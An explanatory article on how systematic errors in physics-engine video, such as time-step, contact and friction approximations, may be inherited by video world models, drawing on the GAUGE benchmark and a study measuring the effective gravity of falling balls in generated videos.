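# How simulator errors in synthetic video can pass into learned world models

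## Simulators, video world models, and how an error could pass between them

A video world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will unfold and outputs the prediction as video frames. Given a picture of a cup near the edge of a table, and often an action such as a push, it generates the next few seconds. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes four uses for such models in robotics: supplying training data, standing in for the environment while a robot learns by trial and error, helping researchers compare policies (the learned rules by which agents choose actions), and letting a robot plan by looking at possible futures. In each use, a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong decision.

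Developers train video world models on recorded video and, increasingly, on clips from simulators. A simulator uses simplified rules, so it can repeat one mistake across thousands of clips. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, give the common warning that if a simulator departs from reality, training can pass the difference on to the model. They state this as a general principle, so experiments are needed to test whether it holds for video models, for which mistakes, and with what effect on an agent.

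### From a simulated scene to a training clip

A physics engine and a renderer together produce simulated video. The physics engine computes how the objects move. It advances the scene in small time steps, works out forces and contacts from approximate rules, and updates each object's position and speed. The renderer turns the scene into images, using the shapes, materials, lights and camera position. Game engines such as Unreal Engine contain both.

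*Building Pretraining Data for World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline, built on Unreal Engine, that separates physics from rendering. In the first stage, a virtual character walks through a 3D level while the engine resolves gravity, slopes and collisions, and the software records the character's position in every frame. In the second stage, a new process replays those positions and renders them slowly at high quality, without running the physics again. Better rendering therefore cannot correct errors in the recorded motion.

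Physics engines approximate because exact physics would take too much computing time. Mei and colleagues identify soft, deformable objects as a weak point, and Liu and David list friction, air resistance and changes of light among the things simulators idealize or ignore. Even careful simulations approximate. The engine that made the rigid-body clips behind *Cosmos 3* (2026), a family of world models from the chip maker NVIDIA, takes 16 physics steps per video frame, or 480 per simulated second. Yet it gives each object a fixed restitution, the share of its speed that the object keeps in a bounce. A real ball usually keeps a smaller share the harder it hits, so a fixed value will be somewhat wrong at some speeds, and at any given speed the error will always be in the same direction.

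A simulator artifact is a systematic difference between simulated video and reality. An appearance error is a mistake in how things look, such as a glass of water that casts a solid black shadow. A dynamics error is a mistake in how things move, such as a dropped tennis ball that bounces almost back to the hand. A sampling error lies in the choice of scenes, so every clip may be flawless. For example, ten thousand kitchen clips might show cups standing, sliding and filling up, but never falling.

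Wang and colleagues report real cases of all of these. Textures can stay blurred in the opening frames of a clip. Characters hover over invisible collision surfaces or pass into the scenery. They walk and stand idle but never jump, run or crawl. The team watches five ten-second clips from each level and discards levels with persistent hovering or heavy interpenetration. An automatic filter then measures only an aesthetic score and average brightness. The team writes that it is an open question how this filtering affects the dynamics a model learns, and that answering it needs controlled experiments.

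The categories can also be hard to tell apart. During replay, a wrong height offset leaves a character floating above the ground even though the engine computed the walk correctly. The fault is in the images, but it looks like a failure of gravity in the clip, which is all a video model receives.

### What the training objective rewards

Most current video models learn by diffusion or a closely related method, flow matching. Both methods add random noise to a clip and train the network to predict how to remove it. To generate a new video, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

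*Cosmos 3* uses flow matching, and its recipe is short enough to follow. An encoder first compresses the clip into an array of numbers, x₀. Training then draws an array of random noise ε of the same size and a noise level σ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

x_σ = σ·ε + (1 − σ)·x₀

The network v receives the blend, the noise level and some context c, such as a caption, a few clean opening frames or an action. Its task is to predict the difference ε − x₀. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average squared error of that prediction:

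L = E ‖ v(x_σ, σ, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

Predicting the difference is equivalent to predicting the clean clip, because subtracting σ times the correct difference from the blend leaves x₀. In the diffusion version that Mei and colleagues describe, the network can instead predict the noise ε itself, also under a squared error.

Only x₀ stands for the truth in the formula, and x₀ is whatever the clip shows. The formula has no term for gravity, energy, friction or where the clip came from. Suppose the engine makes a ball rebound ten percent too high. A network that predicts the correct rebound gets a larger loss than one that predicts the engine's rebound, so training pushes the network toward the engine's version. Under a squared error, the best possible prediction is the average of all the targets that fit the noisy input and the context. If all of those targets contain the same mistake, the average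 does too.

This does not yet mean that the mistake will show up everywhere. When developers mix rendered and real clips, a model that fits the mixture perfectly would follow

p(clip | c) = P(rendered | c)·p_rendered(clip | c) + P(real | c)·p_real(clip | c)

where the weights express how likely it is, given the context, that the clip is a render or a recording. If the opening frame plainly looks like a game, the first weight is close to 1 and the engine's physics wins. If it looks like a phone video, the second weight dominates and real physics wins. A model could in principle keep two sets of physics apart by their looks. Real networks don't fit the mixture perfectly, and they reuse what they learned in one setting in another, so the separation may leak. It also offers little protection where recorded examples hardly exist, and those are the events that developers are keenest to simulate.

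Later stages of development also influence a model's output. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026), an interactive world model, goes through a final round of reinforcement learning with rewards for camera control and video quality. NVIDIA uses a vision-language model to help catch visible simulation artifacts in its robot clips. It also gives its base generators a "negative prompt", a written description of what the output should avoid, including objects that defy gravity. These measures can catch visible errors such as a robot arm passing through a table, but none of them compares the way an object bounces in a video with measurements of a real bounce.

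### A plausible clip and a causal belief

A generated clip can look right and still reveal little about what the model would predict if something in the scene were different. "Causal belief" is shorthand for how a model's prediction changes when a cause in the scene changes, such as the friction of a surface or the force of a push. The term does not imply that the model is convinced of anything. To measure a causal belief, a tester changes one cause, keeps the rest of the scene the same, and compares the two predictions.

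A wooden block that starts sliding across a table at 2 metres per second stops after a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is the starting speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. That distance is about half a metre for μ = 0.4 and about one metre for μ = 0.2. If a model shows the block stopping after 70 centimetres in both cases, each clip looks plausible, but the model gets the causal effect of friction wrong, because halving the friction should double the distance. Another model may make every block slide 10 percent too far and still double the distance correctly.

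*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes the same distinction, arguing that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention and that "visual plausibility is not equivalent to physical correctness". *Cosmos 3* builds part of this distinction into training. It treats actions as "causal variables", on the grounds that one opening image can lead to different futures under different robot commands, and that video alone does not expose a model to such interventions. A tester can therefore vary a push or a steering command directly, but can change friction or mass only through the picture or the caption, which makes it harder to test what the model has learned about their effects.

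### Why developers render video

The most common reason for training on simulated video is that it comes with exact labels. Ordinary footage doesn't record which key press or motor command caused a change on screen, and software has to estimate the camera's path afterwards. A simulator already has this information. The pipeline behind *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026), another interactive world model, records the image, the player's position, the camera's pose and the action in the same engine tick. NVIDIA's rigid-body clips include the speed, spin and displacement of every object in every frame.

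Rare events are another reason to use simulators. Recorded driving is mostly uneventful, and footage of a forklift nearly hitting a worker is scarce and hard to release. In a simulator, the developer can make these events happen. *AlayaWorld* (2026) uses real recordings to anchor the model in natural appearance and layout, and synthetic renderings to supply controlled camera motion and unusual interactions.

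Simulation also gives researchers control over conditions. The engine of *WorldRover* (2026), a system for producing annotated exploration videos, can render the same route through a scene from several viewpoints, under different environmental states, or with every surface in plain white. NVIDIA replays each driving scenario in up to ten variations of daylight, cloud, road material and vehicles. This control also makes it possible to study inherited error (an error in a model's predictions that comes from an artifact in its training clips). For example, a researcher who sets the gravity in the clips knows what value to look for in the predictions.

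### What developers disclose about their training data

NVIDIA discloses more about its training data than most developers do. *Cosmos 3* first trains its generator on 347.7 million video clips, drawn from 3 billion source videos. It adds the company's five simulated datasets in a later stage, called "mid-training", because the earlier collection contains too few rare but important scenes from robotics, driving and warehouses. NVIDIA has released all five datasets.

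| Dataset | Content | Listed size | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDG-PhyxSim | colliding, rolling and falling objects | 76,489 runs, four cameras each | ten scene families |
| SDG-RobotSim | robot motion, manipulation, collisions | 208,022 or 386,270 clips | several robot types |
| SDG-DriveSim | rare traffic situations | 264,000 clips | nine maps, three pedestrian animation variations |
| SDG-SynHuman | digital humans | 236,937 clips | 4,050 characters, 398 environments |
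| SDG-Warehouse | industrial accidents and box handling | 122,952 clips | four scenarios; fires make up 36% |

(The overview and the detailed description give different totals for the robot data.) The last column shows how sampling errors can arise without carelessness. For example, one collection was built to cover emergencies, and more than a third of its warehouse clips show a fire.

*Cosmos 3* does not state how much of the mid-training video came from simulators. It breaks the mixture down only by purpose: 46.0% high-quality clips from the earlier pool, 43.9% clips from fields such as robotics and driving, and 10.1% difficult cases. If each clip were counted once, simulated clips would make up between 1 and 2 percent of the 74.7 million at this stage. But developers often show a model some sources more frequently than others, and the clips differ greatly in length, so the effective share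 could be well above or below that. For images, the paper reports a synthetic share of 36%. For the final tuning of the version that animates still pictures, NVIDIA reports about 20,000 synthetic clips, which make up roughly 6% of the training tokens (the units into which the model divides its data). In both cases "synthetic" also covers pictures and clips that other AI models generated, so neither percentage is the share from simulators.

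*Wizard* (2026), a world model that users control in real time, was trained on 56.1 hours of clips, including 3.3 hours (about 6%) of scripted boss fights from Unreal Engine and 11 hours (20%) in a separate category called "synthetic data". Such a breakdown is unusual. The data section of *DreamX-World 1.0* describes the Unreal Engine part as "a substantial portion". *Matrix-Game 3.0* draws on more than 1,000 Unreal Engine scenes alongside gameplay and real video, but the number of scenes does not show what share of the training data they make up. Nor does the total of roughly 8,800 hours that Wang and colleagues rendered for a model called EchoWM. They remark that papers on world models typically mention the synthetic portion only as one component of a larger system.

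Large commercial developers disclose less. Since January 1, 2026, California has required developers of generative AI systems to publish documentation of their training data (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). According to the legal news site Mondaq, the documentation must state whether the developer used synthetic data generation and may also describe its purpose. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms that the company uses synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared the disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic and found that both give general categories and identify no specific datasets. Readers cannot tell from such documents whether a given video model was trained on rendered video, or on how much.

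### Four claims to test

To test how its simulated clips affect a model, NVIDIA fine-tuned (further trained) the smaller pre-trained *Cosmos 3* generator on each of the five datasets alone and then on all of them together, and scored the results on a public benchmark. Most of the changes were small, and many were improvements. But the score for scenes with people fell in all six cases, by between 0.38 and 0.69 points from 85.46, even after training on the dataset of digital humans. NVIDIA attributes this drop to the sim-to-real gap, the loss in performance when a system trained in simulation is used in the real world.

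That may well be right, but the score cannot show which artifact the model picked up, and further training on any narrow collection might lower the score by a few tenths of a point. A good score also doesn't rule out an inherited error. The colliding-objects dataset raised the benchmark's physics score by 0.14 points, but that doesn't show whether the balls in the model's videos now fall at the right rate. Four separate claims must hold, each supported by its own evidence, to conclude that the agent acts wrongly because the simulator is imperfect.

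1. The clips contain a systematic error. Researchers can show this by comparing simulated motion with measured motion, or with a law that certainly applies, over many clips. The difference has to keep its direction, because scatter that averages out gives a model nothing consistent to learn. For a sampling error the comparison is a count: how often something happens in the clips, and how often in the world.

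2. The model learns the error. A wrong bounce in a generated video is not enough, since video models break physics without any help from a simulator. Mei and colleagues describe objects that appear, vanish or deform for no reason. The evidence should come from two models that differ only in their training clips, and from an effective parameter, meaning the value of gravity, friction or speed that best explains the motion in the generated video. If the engine's gravity was 10 percent too weak, the effective gravity should come out low by a similar amount, and it should move when the researchers change the engine's setting.

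3. The error governs predictions about real-looking scenes and changed causes. A model may reproduce the engine's physics in rendered scenes and nowhere else, so the test has to start from photographs or recorded frames. It also has to vary the cause, with heights, pushes or surfaces outside the training range, and check the response against reality. Domain randomization, which means training across many random simulator settings, complicates the test because the clips then contain no single wrong value to look for.

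4. An agent's behaviour changes as a result. Here the comparison needs the same agent and the same task with two world models, one with the error and one without, and then a look at which actions the agent chooses and how they turn out in the real world. A prediction can be wrong without doing harm. A robot that looks again after every small movement can correct for a block that slid a few centimetres too far, whereas a robot that has thrown the block cannot. Failures with other causes, such as a worn gripper or a badly calibrated camera, have to be the same on both sides of the comparison.

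## How far physics engines depart from measured motion

To show that simulated clips contain a systematic error, researchers need to record a real event and run the same event in the engine. Roboticists have usually made such comparisons for one kind of object at a time. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) review this work in *GAUGE*. Collins and colleagues compared simulated and recorded robot manipulation in 2020, Acosta, Yang and Posa compared high-speed impacts in 2021, and Blanco-Mulero and colleagues tested four engines on cloth in 2024. The rigid-body studies found that accuracy depends heavily on the shape of the contact, friction and how each engine is calibrated. Several earlier projects also tuned the simulator to the same recordings they then scored it against, which makes the simulator look more accurate than it is.

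*GAUGE* (August 2026) applies one scoring method to rigid objects, cloth and foam, and takes the material properties from separate measurements. It also tests video models on some of the same experiments, which allows a rough comparison between the errors of physics engines and those of models that may have learned from them.

### The experiments and the score

The benchmark has 22 task families: eight with rigid objects, one with a rope, six with textiles and seven with soft solids such as foam. Sixteen infrared cameras track reflective markers inside a two-metre cube with sub-millimetre accuracy. The team ran 20 trials of each task, or about 1,560 counting all variants and materials. It measured friction by sliding blocks down an incline, and restitution by comparing speeds before and after a collision on an air rail. It measured the stiffness of the cloth and foam with fabric-testing instruments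 and compression tests.

The team then rebuilt 14 of the tasks in three engines: Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. For rigid objects, Isaac Sim, which is NVIDIA's robot simulator, uses the PhysX engine, Genesis uses its own solver, and Newton uses MuJoCo, an older robotics engine. The team entered the measured properties and left every other setting at its default. The engines took 180 steps per simulated second for rigid objects and cloth, and 900 for foam, to stop the calculation from diverging.

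The basic error is a root mean square, taken over the T recorded frames:

E = √( (1/T) · Σ ‖ g_sim(t) − g_real(t) ‖² )

For a rigid object, g is its position; for cloth, it is the curvature at each marker; and for foam, it is the areas of the small triangles between markers. The reference g_real is the average over the repeated real trials. Because those trials differ a little, the team also computes E for each real trial against the average, and divides the engine's error by the mean of these values. A normalized error of 1 means that the simulation is as far from the average as a typical real trial, and a lower value means that it is closer.

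| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal block sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal block on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Plastic wedge dropped into a groove | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Rubber ball falling and bouncing | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Satin, stretching | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Satin, sagging | 7.94 | 11.73 | 19.90 |
| Satin, flinging | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
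| Soft foam, stretching | 16.15 | 10.05 | 15.46 |
| Soft foam, twisting | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |

The ratios need some care because their denominator, the spread of the real trials, varies a great deal. Isaac Sim's errors on stretched satin and stretched rayon are nearly equal (about 0.15 and 0.18 in the units of the curvature measure), but it scores 0.73 on satin and 7.43 on rayon. The satin score is lower mostly because the real satin trials varied about nine times as much as the rayon ones.

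### Where the engines match and where they miss

The engines simulate sliding more accurately than other kinds of motion. Isaac Sim and Genesis both stay within the variation in the real motion for the metal block on the slope and on the turntable. But the ranking of the three engines reverses at another turntable speed, with errors of 5.70 for Isaac Sim, 3.09 for Genesis and 1.97 for Newton.

Newton's largest errors on the slope occur in a condition where the other two engines' errors are only 0.01 to 0.08. Errors that small suggest that the real block did not move. If the distances are in millimetres, as their size suggests, Newton's block seems to have moved a little over a centimetre within 0.3 seconds, whether it was wood, plastic or metal. Such clips would train a video model on objects that creep down slopes where they should rest.

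All three engines simulate bouncing poorly. Isaac Sim has the lowest error, at 15.63 times the real variation, or about 8 centimetres. Part of this error comes from timing. A ball moving at 3 metres per second covers 10 centimetres between two frames at 30 frames per second, so a slightly early bounce produces an error of this size. Wang and colleagues also compute a second score that allows the two recordings to shift relative to each other in time. Isaac Sim's score then drops to 5.58, while the other two engines stay above 14, so their errors involve more than the moment of impact.

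Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging metal balls, tests whether a collision passes momentum along the row. In the real cradle, the last ball leaves with about 93% of the first ball's momentum. The physics engines Isaac Sim and Newton reach only 20% and 26% of that value, and Genesis produces no usable run. The real balls hang still for up to 0.38 seconds between impacts, whereas the simulated ones never come to rest.

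The accuracy of simulated cloth can depend heavily on the kind of motion. For the same satin, Isaac Sim's error rises from 0.73 when the cloth stretches to 128.26 when it is flung. Genesis has a flinging error of only 8.54, so fast cloth can be simulated much more accurately, but no engine comes near the real variation. For soft foam, the lowest error in every test is around ten or more.

These results are for default settings, and a careful developer could do better. Coppelia Robotics' *Physics engine differences* explains that the defaults in the company's own simulator are meant to work in most situations, and that users often have to fine-tune them for stability or realism. The makers of large video datasets may not do this for every scene. *GAUGE* also covers only a few materials and no fluids, so it does not show how inaccurate a simulated pour or splash is.

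The root-mean-square errors have no sign, so they cannot establish the kind of systematic error that matters for training. They show that a simulated ball is in the wrong place, but not whether simulated balls consistently bounce too low or too high across many heights and materials. The cradle error does have a direction, since both engines lose momentum, and so does the error in the creeping block.

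### Where the errors come from

Some of the error may come from the inputs. *GAUGE* describes the cradle to video models in a caption that gives the restitution between the balls as 0.20. In a simple collision between equal balls, the struck ball leaves with (1 + e)/2 of the incoming speed, where e is the restitution. With e = 0.20, four such collisions in a row would pass on 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the speed. To pass on 93%, the balls would need a restitution of about 0.96. If the engines received the same 0.20, they were bound to fail, and their low scores mostly reflect a bad parameter.

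Other errors arise because an engine computes positions only at the end of each time step. A ball travelling at 4 metres per second moves 2.2 centimetres per step at 180 steps per second, and 6.7 centimetres at 60, which is more than the diameter of the ball in the experiment. The ball can be well inside the floor before the engine detects a contact. Rapier's *Integration parameters* page gives the engine's default time step as 1/60 of a second, chosen with video games and animation in mind, and warns that large steps may miss collisions.

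Engines also soften contact. Computing the exact forces for hard objects with friction is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. MuJoCo instead lets objects sink into each other slightly while a force like that of a damped spring pushes them apart, according to its *Computation* chapter. By default this spring is critically damped, according to MuJoCo's modelling guide, so it returns to rest without overshooting, and a dropped ball hardly bounces. A user who wants a bounce has to choose a stiffness and a damping, and the measured restitution does not translate directly into either. The contact also lasts too long. The spring's default time constant is 20 milliseconds, while real metal balls touch for well under one, so in a simulated Newton's cradle several balls can push on each other at once instead of passing the impact along.

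PhysX accepts a restitution value directly, but the manual for Unity, a game engine that uses PhysX, lists a default bounce of 0 and describes a speed threshold for bouncing. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported in *Physics Material Restitution in Newton Physics in 6.0.1* that Newton ignored the restitution setting. This single report may not apply to the version of Newton in *GAUGE*, though it would be consistent with the poor bounce.

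Specialists disagree about how much softened contact matters. Lecture slides from the French robotics laboratory LAAS-CNRS list "magic" forces as one drawback of softened contact, because two surfaces can keep pushing each other apart when they are already separating. MuJoCo's developers acknowledge the effect but call it small. They add that real materials deform too, so hard contact is also an approximation. That defence seems fair for a rubber ball or a gripper pad, but it is weaker for steel.

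Physics engines also simplify friction. In the textbook law, the greatest sideways force a contact can resist is the same in every direction, which makes the set of allowed forces a cone. MuJoCo replaces the cone with a pyramid by default, though its guide recommends trying the more realistic cone. A four-sided pyramid that fits inside the cone allows up to 29% less friction midway between its edges than along them. The guide also states that slow slippage is a property of the contact model "by design", and offers an extra solver that suppresses it. This may be connected with Newton's creeping blocks, but *GAUGE* does not trace the error to a setting. Simulators that require more computation smooth friction too. *PhyVisGen* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulates soft robot grippers with a method that prevents objects from overlapping but still smooths friction.

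Small errors in each step can also add or remove energy. MuJoCo's developers describe a complicated pendulum that gains energy under one stepping rule until the simulation breaks down, loses energy under another and conserves it well under a third. In *GAUGE*, a simple pendulum gains 4.1% of its energy in Genesis over 3,000 frames, and loses 3.4% in Isaac Sim and 2.2% in Newton.

The pendulum's period is about 10% too long in Isaac Sim and Newton, possibly because of missing friction rather than errors in time-stepping. A pendulum released from the horizontal takes about 18% longer per swing than one making small swings. Friction gradually shrinks the real pendulum's swings, which shortens its period. A simulated pendulum without that friction would keep making wide, slow swings, as an ideal pendulum does, and so would not match the one in the laboratory.

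The three engines describe cloth with different parameters, so the team had to convert its stiffness measurements separately for each one, and the conversions were inexact. Genesis has no separate input for resistance to shearing. Isaac Sim and Newton assume that fabric is equally stretchy in all directions, which woven cloth is not, and the team substituted fixed values where the measurements did not fit that assumption. The flinging errors therefore reflect both the engines' calculations and the quality of the conversions.

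### A falling ball, step by step

The effect of the time step is easiest to see without any contact at all. Many engines use a rule called semi-implicit Euler. In each step of length h, the engine first updates the speed and then uses the new speed to update the position:

v_new = v + g·h

x_new = x + v_new·h

Suppose that a ball starts from rest. After n steps its speed is n·g·h, which is exactly right. The distance it has fallen is

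x = g·h²·(1 + 2 + … + n) = g·h²·n(n + 1)/2

With T = n·h for the total time, this becomes

x = ½·g·T²·(1 + 1/n)

A ball dropped from rest should fall ½·g·T² in time T. When the engine divides that time into n equal steps, the ball falls too far by a fraction 1/n, because the engine moves it through each whole step at the speed it should reach only at the end of the step.

At 60 steps per second, a half-second fall takes 30 steps. The ball should drop 1.226 metres but drops 1.267, which is about 4 centimetres, or 1/30, too far. Calculating gravity from the simulated distance and time as 2x/T² gives 10.14 m/s² instead of 9.81. This is a systematic dynamics error, because it has the same direction in every clip. The relative error is larger for shorter falls and doubles to 1/15 over a quarter of a second. If the engine moved the ball using its speed at the start of each step instead of the end,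 the ball would fall short by the same fraction.

Smaller steps reduce the error quickly. At the 180 steps per second of *GAUGE*, the same fall is 1.4 centimetres too long and the apparent gravity is 9.92. At the 480 steps per second of NVIDIA's rigid-body clips, an engine using this rule would make the fall 5 millimetres too long, and the apparent gravity would be 9.85.

The measured value of gravity also depends on the fitting method. The extra distance grows in proportion to time, as if the ball had started with a downward speed of g·h/2, or about 8 centimetres per second at 60 steps per second. A fit that allows for an unknown starting speed will recover 9.81 m/s² and show no error, but one that sets the starting speed to zero will give too high a value. Researchers who look for an engine's gravity in a model's videos should therefore first apply the same fit to the engine's own clips.

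### The same experiments in generated video

*GAUGE* gives six video models the opening image of a real experiment and a caption describing the objects, including their weights and, in most cases, friction and restitution. NVIDIA's two Cosmos 3 models, Alibaba's Wan-2.2 and Wan-2.7, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 then generate the rest of the video. Software tracks the moving object, and an object of known size in the picture sets the scale. For the bouncing ball, *GAUGE* uses only the first fall, plots distance against time squared, and calculates the acceleration from the slope.

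The table gives the results with the ordinary caption. Its last column is calculated here from the reported periods, because gravity is proportional to 1/period² for a given pendulum and similar swings.

| Model | Acceleration of the falling ball (m/s²) | Pendulum period (s) | Gravity implied by the period (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real experiment | 9.81 | 1.06 | 9.81 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 0.45 | 2.36 | 2.0 |
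| Cosmos3-Super-I2V | 0.076 | 17.95 | 0.03 |
| Wan-2.2 | 0.051 | 6.03 | 0.3 |
| Wan-2.7 | 0.16 | 1.83 | 3.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1.84 | 3.13 | 1.1 |
| Genie 3 | −0.052 | 1.90 | 3.1 |

The best falling ball, from Seedance 2.0, accelerates at less than a fifth of the real rate. It would need about a second to fall one metre, instead of 0.45 seconds. Genie 3's negative value means its ball drifted upward on average. Blocks on a slope also accelerate too slowly in most cases. The real accelerations are near 2.6 m/s², but every generated block accelerates at 0.90 m/s² or less, except one wooden block at 2.06 m/s².

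The models often reproduce the shape of a motion much better than its timing or acceleration. Genie 3's pendulum fits a smooth, slowly fading oscillation almost perfectly (0.99 out of 1), but each swing takes nearly twice as long as it should. The team also tried a version of NVIDIA's "negative prompt", which describes what a video should avoid. With it, the fall in Cosmos3-Super-I2V came closest of all to the curve of a steady acceleration, but the acceleration was 0.088 m/s², less than 1% of gravity. The negative prompt made the shape of the motion much worse for the same model's wooden block on a slope.

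The errors in the generated videos do not match those of the simulators, even though at least the Cosmos models trained on simulated falling objects. Time steps make simulated balls fall slightly too far, by 3% in the worked example and by less in careful simulations. The generated balls fall far too slowly, which is a common fault of video models. The Cosmos models would have scored far better if they had reproduced their engine's motion accurately.

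The errors are also inconsistent. An engine with the wrong gravity setting would produce the same wrong gravity in a falling ball and a pendulum. In Wan-2.7's videos, the ball's motion implies a gravity of 0.16 m/s², and the pendulum's implies about 3.3 m/s². The model does not seem to use any single value of gravity, so there is no obvious constant it could have taken from a simulator.

World models could still inherit errors from physics engines. An inherited error of a few percent would be undetectable in a model that gets gravity wrong by 80% or more, and even a large one could go unnoticed among the model's other errors. But wrong physics in a generated video is not by itself evidence that the error came from an engine.

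Seedance 2.0 passes on 24% of the momentum in the cradle, and the Newton engine passes on about 24% once the normalization is undone. This match is weak evidence that Seedance learned the loss from simulated video, because the video score averages over all the swings the software could identify, while the engine score counts only the first impact. The caption also described the collisions as "moderately inelastic" and gave the doubtful restitution of 0.20, so a model could have lost the momentum by following the caption, without ever having seen a simulated cradle.

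## Changing a video model's gravity with rendered clips

*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) found that video models make balls fall too slowly, eight months before *GAUGE* found the same. The researchers then trained a model on 100 clips rendered in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and the balls in its videos fell much faster. Gravity is useful for studying inherited error because it is a single number that researchers can set in the clips and measure in the model's videos.

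### Measuring gravity from a fall

A ball that starts from rest at height h lands after a time t, where h = ½·g·t². Solving for g gives the effective gravity:

g_eff = 2h/t²

The team builds a scene with a sports ball at a known height h, between 0.5 and 4 metres above the ground. It renders the opening image and gives it to a video model with a caption describing a ball that "falls naturally under gravity". The model generates about two seconds of video. Tracking software records the landing as the moment when the ball is close to the ground and has almost stopped moving down. If the ball takes one second to fall one metre, the effective gravity is 2 m/s², about a fifth of the real value.

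This measure is imprecise for short drops. At 24 frames per second, a real half-metre fall lasts just under eight frames, so recording the landing one frame late lowers the measured acceleration by about 22%. The measure also cannot distinguish a delayed start from slow acceleration. If a ball hangs in the air for a quarter of a second and then falls one metre at the correct rate, its measured acceleration is 4.1 m/s².

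The length of the video also limits how low the measured acceleration can be. A ball that lands at the end of a two-second clip gives a value of h/2, so a four-metre drop cannot give less than 2 m/s². Balls still in the air at the end have no landing time, and the team does not explain how it counted them. If it left them out, the true averages are lower than the reported ones.

The team tested each model on 75 drops with four random seeds, which set the noise the model starts from. The supplement to the published version, *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2026), lists the following values in m/s². In model names, the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters. The results in the last two columns are corrected for playback speed.

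| Model | Mean | Middle half of results | Mean, corrected | Middle half, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 0.68–2.24 | 10.34 | 3.74–12.75 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 0.55–1.92 | 10.86 | 4.02–14.20 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 0.48–2.72 | 13.85 | 3.23–18.93 |
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 1.00–3.38 | 9.39 | 4.17–13.69 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 0.77–2.41 | 10.24 | 4.60–13.05 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 0.63–2.04 | 13.78 | 4.11–14.11 |

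On average, the balls fall at 15 to 23% of Earth's gravity. Larger models do no better. Wan 14B has a higher mean than Wan 5B only because of a few extreme results, and its median is slightly lower. Longer captions do not reliably help. When the captions included the ball's size, the drop height and a gravity of 9.8 m/s², Wan 5B's gravity rose slightly to 2.06 m/s², but Veo 3's fell from 2.27 to 1.63 m/s².

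### Slow motion or inconsistent physics

A slow fall could be a correct fall in slow motion. A generated video doesn't specify how much real time passes between frames, and if it shows events s times too slowly, the effective gravity is s² times too low. To test this explanation, the team measured the factor by which falls lasted too long in 30 of the drops, then sped up the other 45 by the average, which was 2.43 for Wan 5B.

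Correcting for playback speed brings the mean close to 9.81 m/s² for most models, but it multiplies every result by the same number, so the relative spread doesn't change. Half of Wan 5B's corrected results still lie outside the range from 4.6 to 13.1 m/s². A single error in playback speed therefore cannot explain the falls.

The team also calculated a separate correction for each scene, using two seeds to correct the other two, and reports no substantial improvement. Veo 3 looks like an exception, because half of its results then fall between 8.6 and 11.1 m/s². Its slowdown therefore seems to vary between scenes but stay fairly consistent within each one. This could happen if the model got the size or playback speed wrong separately for each scene.

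A test with two balls avoids this problem, because both balls share the same scene and the same clock. The model receives an image of two identical balls at different heights, h₁ and h₂, with a caption that describes both being dropped. If they start to fall together, their landing times should satisfy

t₁² = 2h₁/g and t₂² = 2h₂/g

and dividing one equation by the other gives

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

When two balls are dropped from different heights, the ratio of their squared fall times equals the ratio of the heights, whatever the strength of gravity. Errors in the scene's scale or the frame rate also cancel out, because a scale error multiplies both heights by the same factor and a frame rate error multiplies both times by the same factor. For example, balls dropped from 1 and 4 metres land after 0.45 and 0.90 seconds on Earth, and after 1.11 and 2.22 seconds on the Moon. The ratio of the squared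 times is 1/4 in both places.

None of the untouched models follows this rule across the 50 test scenes. The team also counts how many extra frames the upper ball needs to fall as far as the lower ball fell before landing, which should be zero. On average, the upper ball is 6.7 frames (more than a quarter of a second) late in Veo 3's videos and 4.2 frames early in Wan 5B's. In single videos the difference can reach 30 frames in either direction. The team describes this as a violation of Galileo's principle that all objects fall at the same rate, although the balls are identical, so the test covers differences in height but not in weight.

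The two-ball test cannot detect gravity that is consistent but wrong, so an accurate video of balls falling on the Moon would pass it. A model that had learned one wrong value from a physics engine would pass this test but fail the single-ball test. The untouched models fail both, which agrees with the finding in *GAUGE* that Wan-2.7's falling ball and pendulum imply very different gravities.

### Training on 100 clips

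To change the model's gravity, Thozhiyoor and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Where the model has a large matrix of weights W, the adapted model uses

W + B·A

where B and A are two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W. The width they share, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. The team used a rank of 32, which adds about 80 million trainable numbers to a model with 5 billion. Each of the 100 clips shows a single sports ball falling in front of a photographic background, and none of the backgrounds appears in the test. Training took about six hours on two graphics processors.

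The adapter raised Wan 5B's average effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², or 65% of the real value. At that gravity, a ball takes 0.56 seconds to fall one metre, compared with 1.05 seconds before training and 0.45 seconds in reality. The results still vary widely, with half outside the range from 3.95 to 8.65 m/s². A similar adapter raised Wan 14B's effective gravity from 2.18 to 5.51 m/s².

A larger adapter did not close the remaining gap. Doubling the rank to 64 gave 6.11 m/s², while ranks of 16 and 8 gave 5.64 and 3.07 m/s². The team also retrained all of Wan 5B's weights on the same 100 clips with a two-stage method from earlier work, which gave 4.07 m/s². They had to run that method at a lower resolution to save computing time, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

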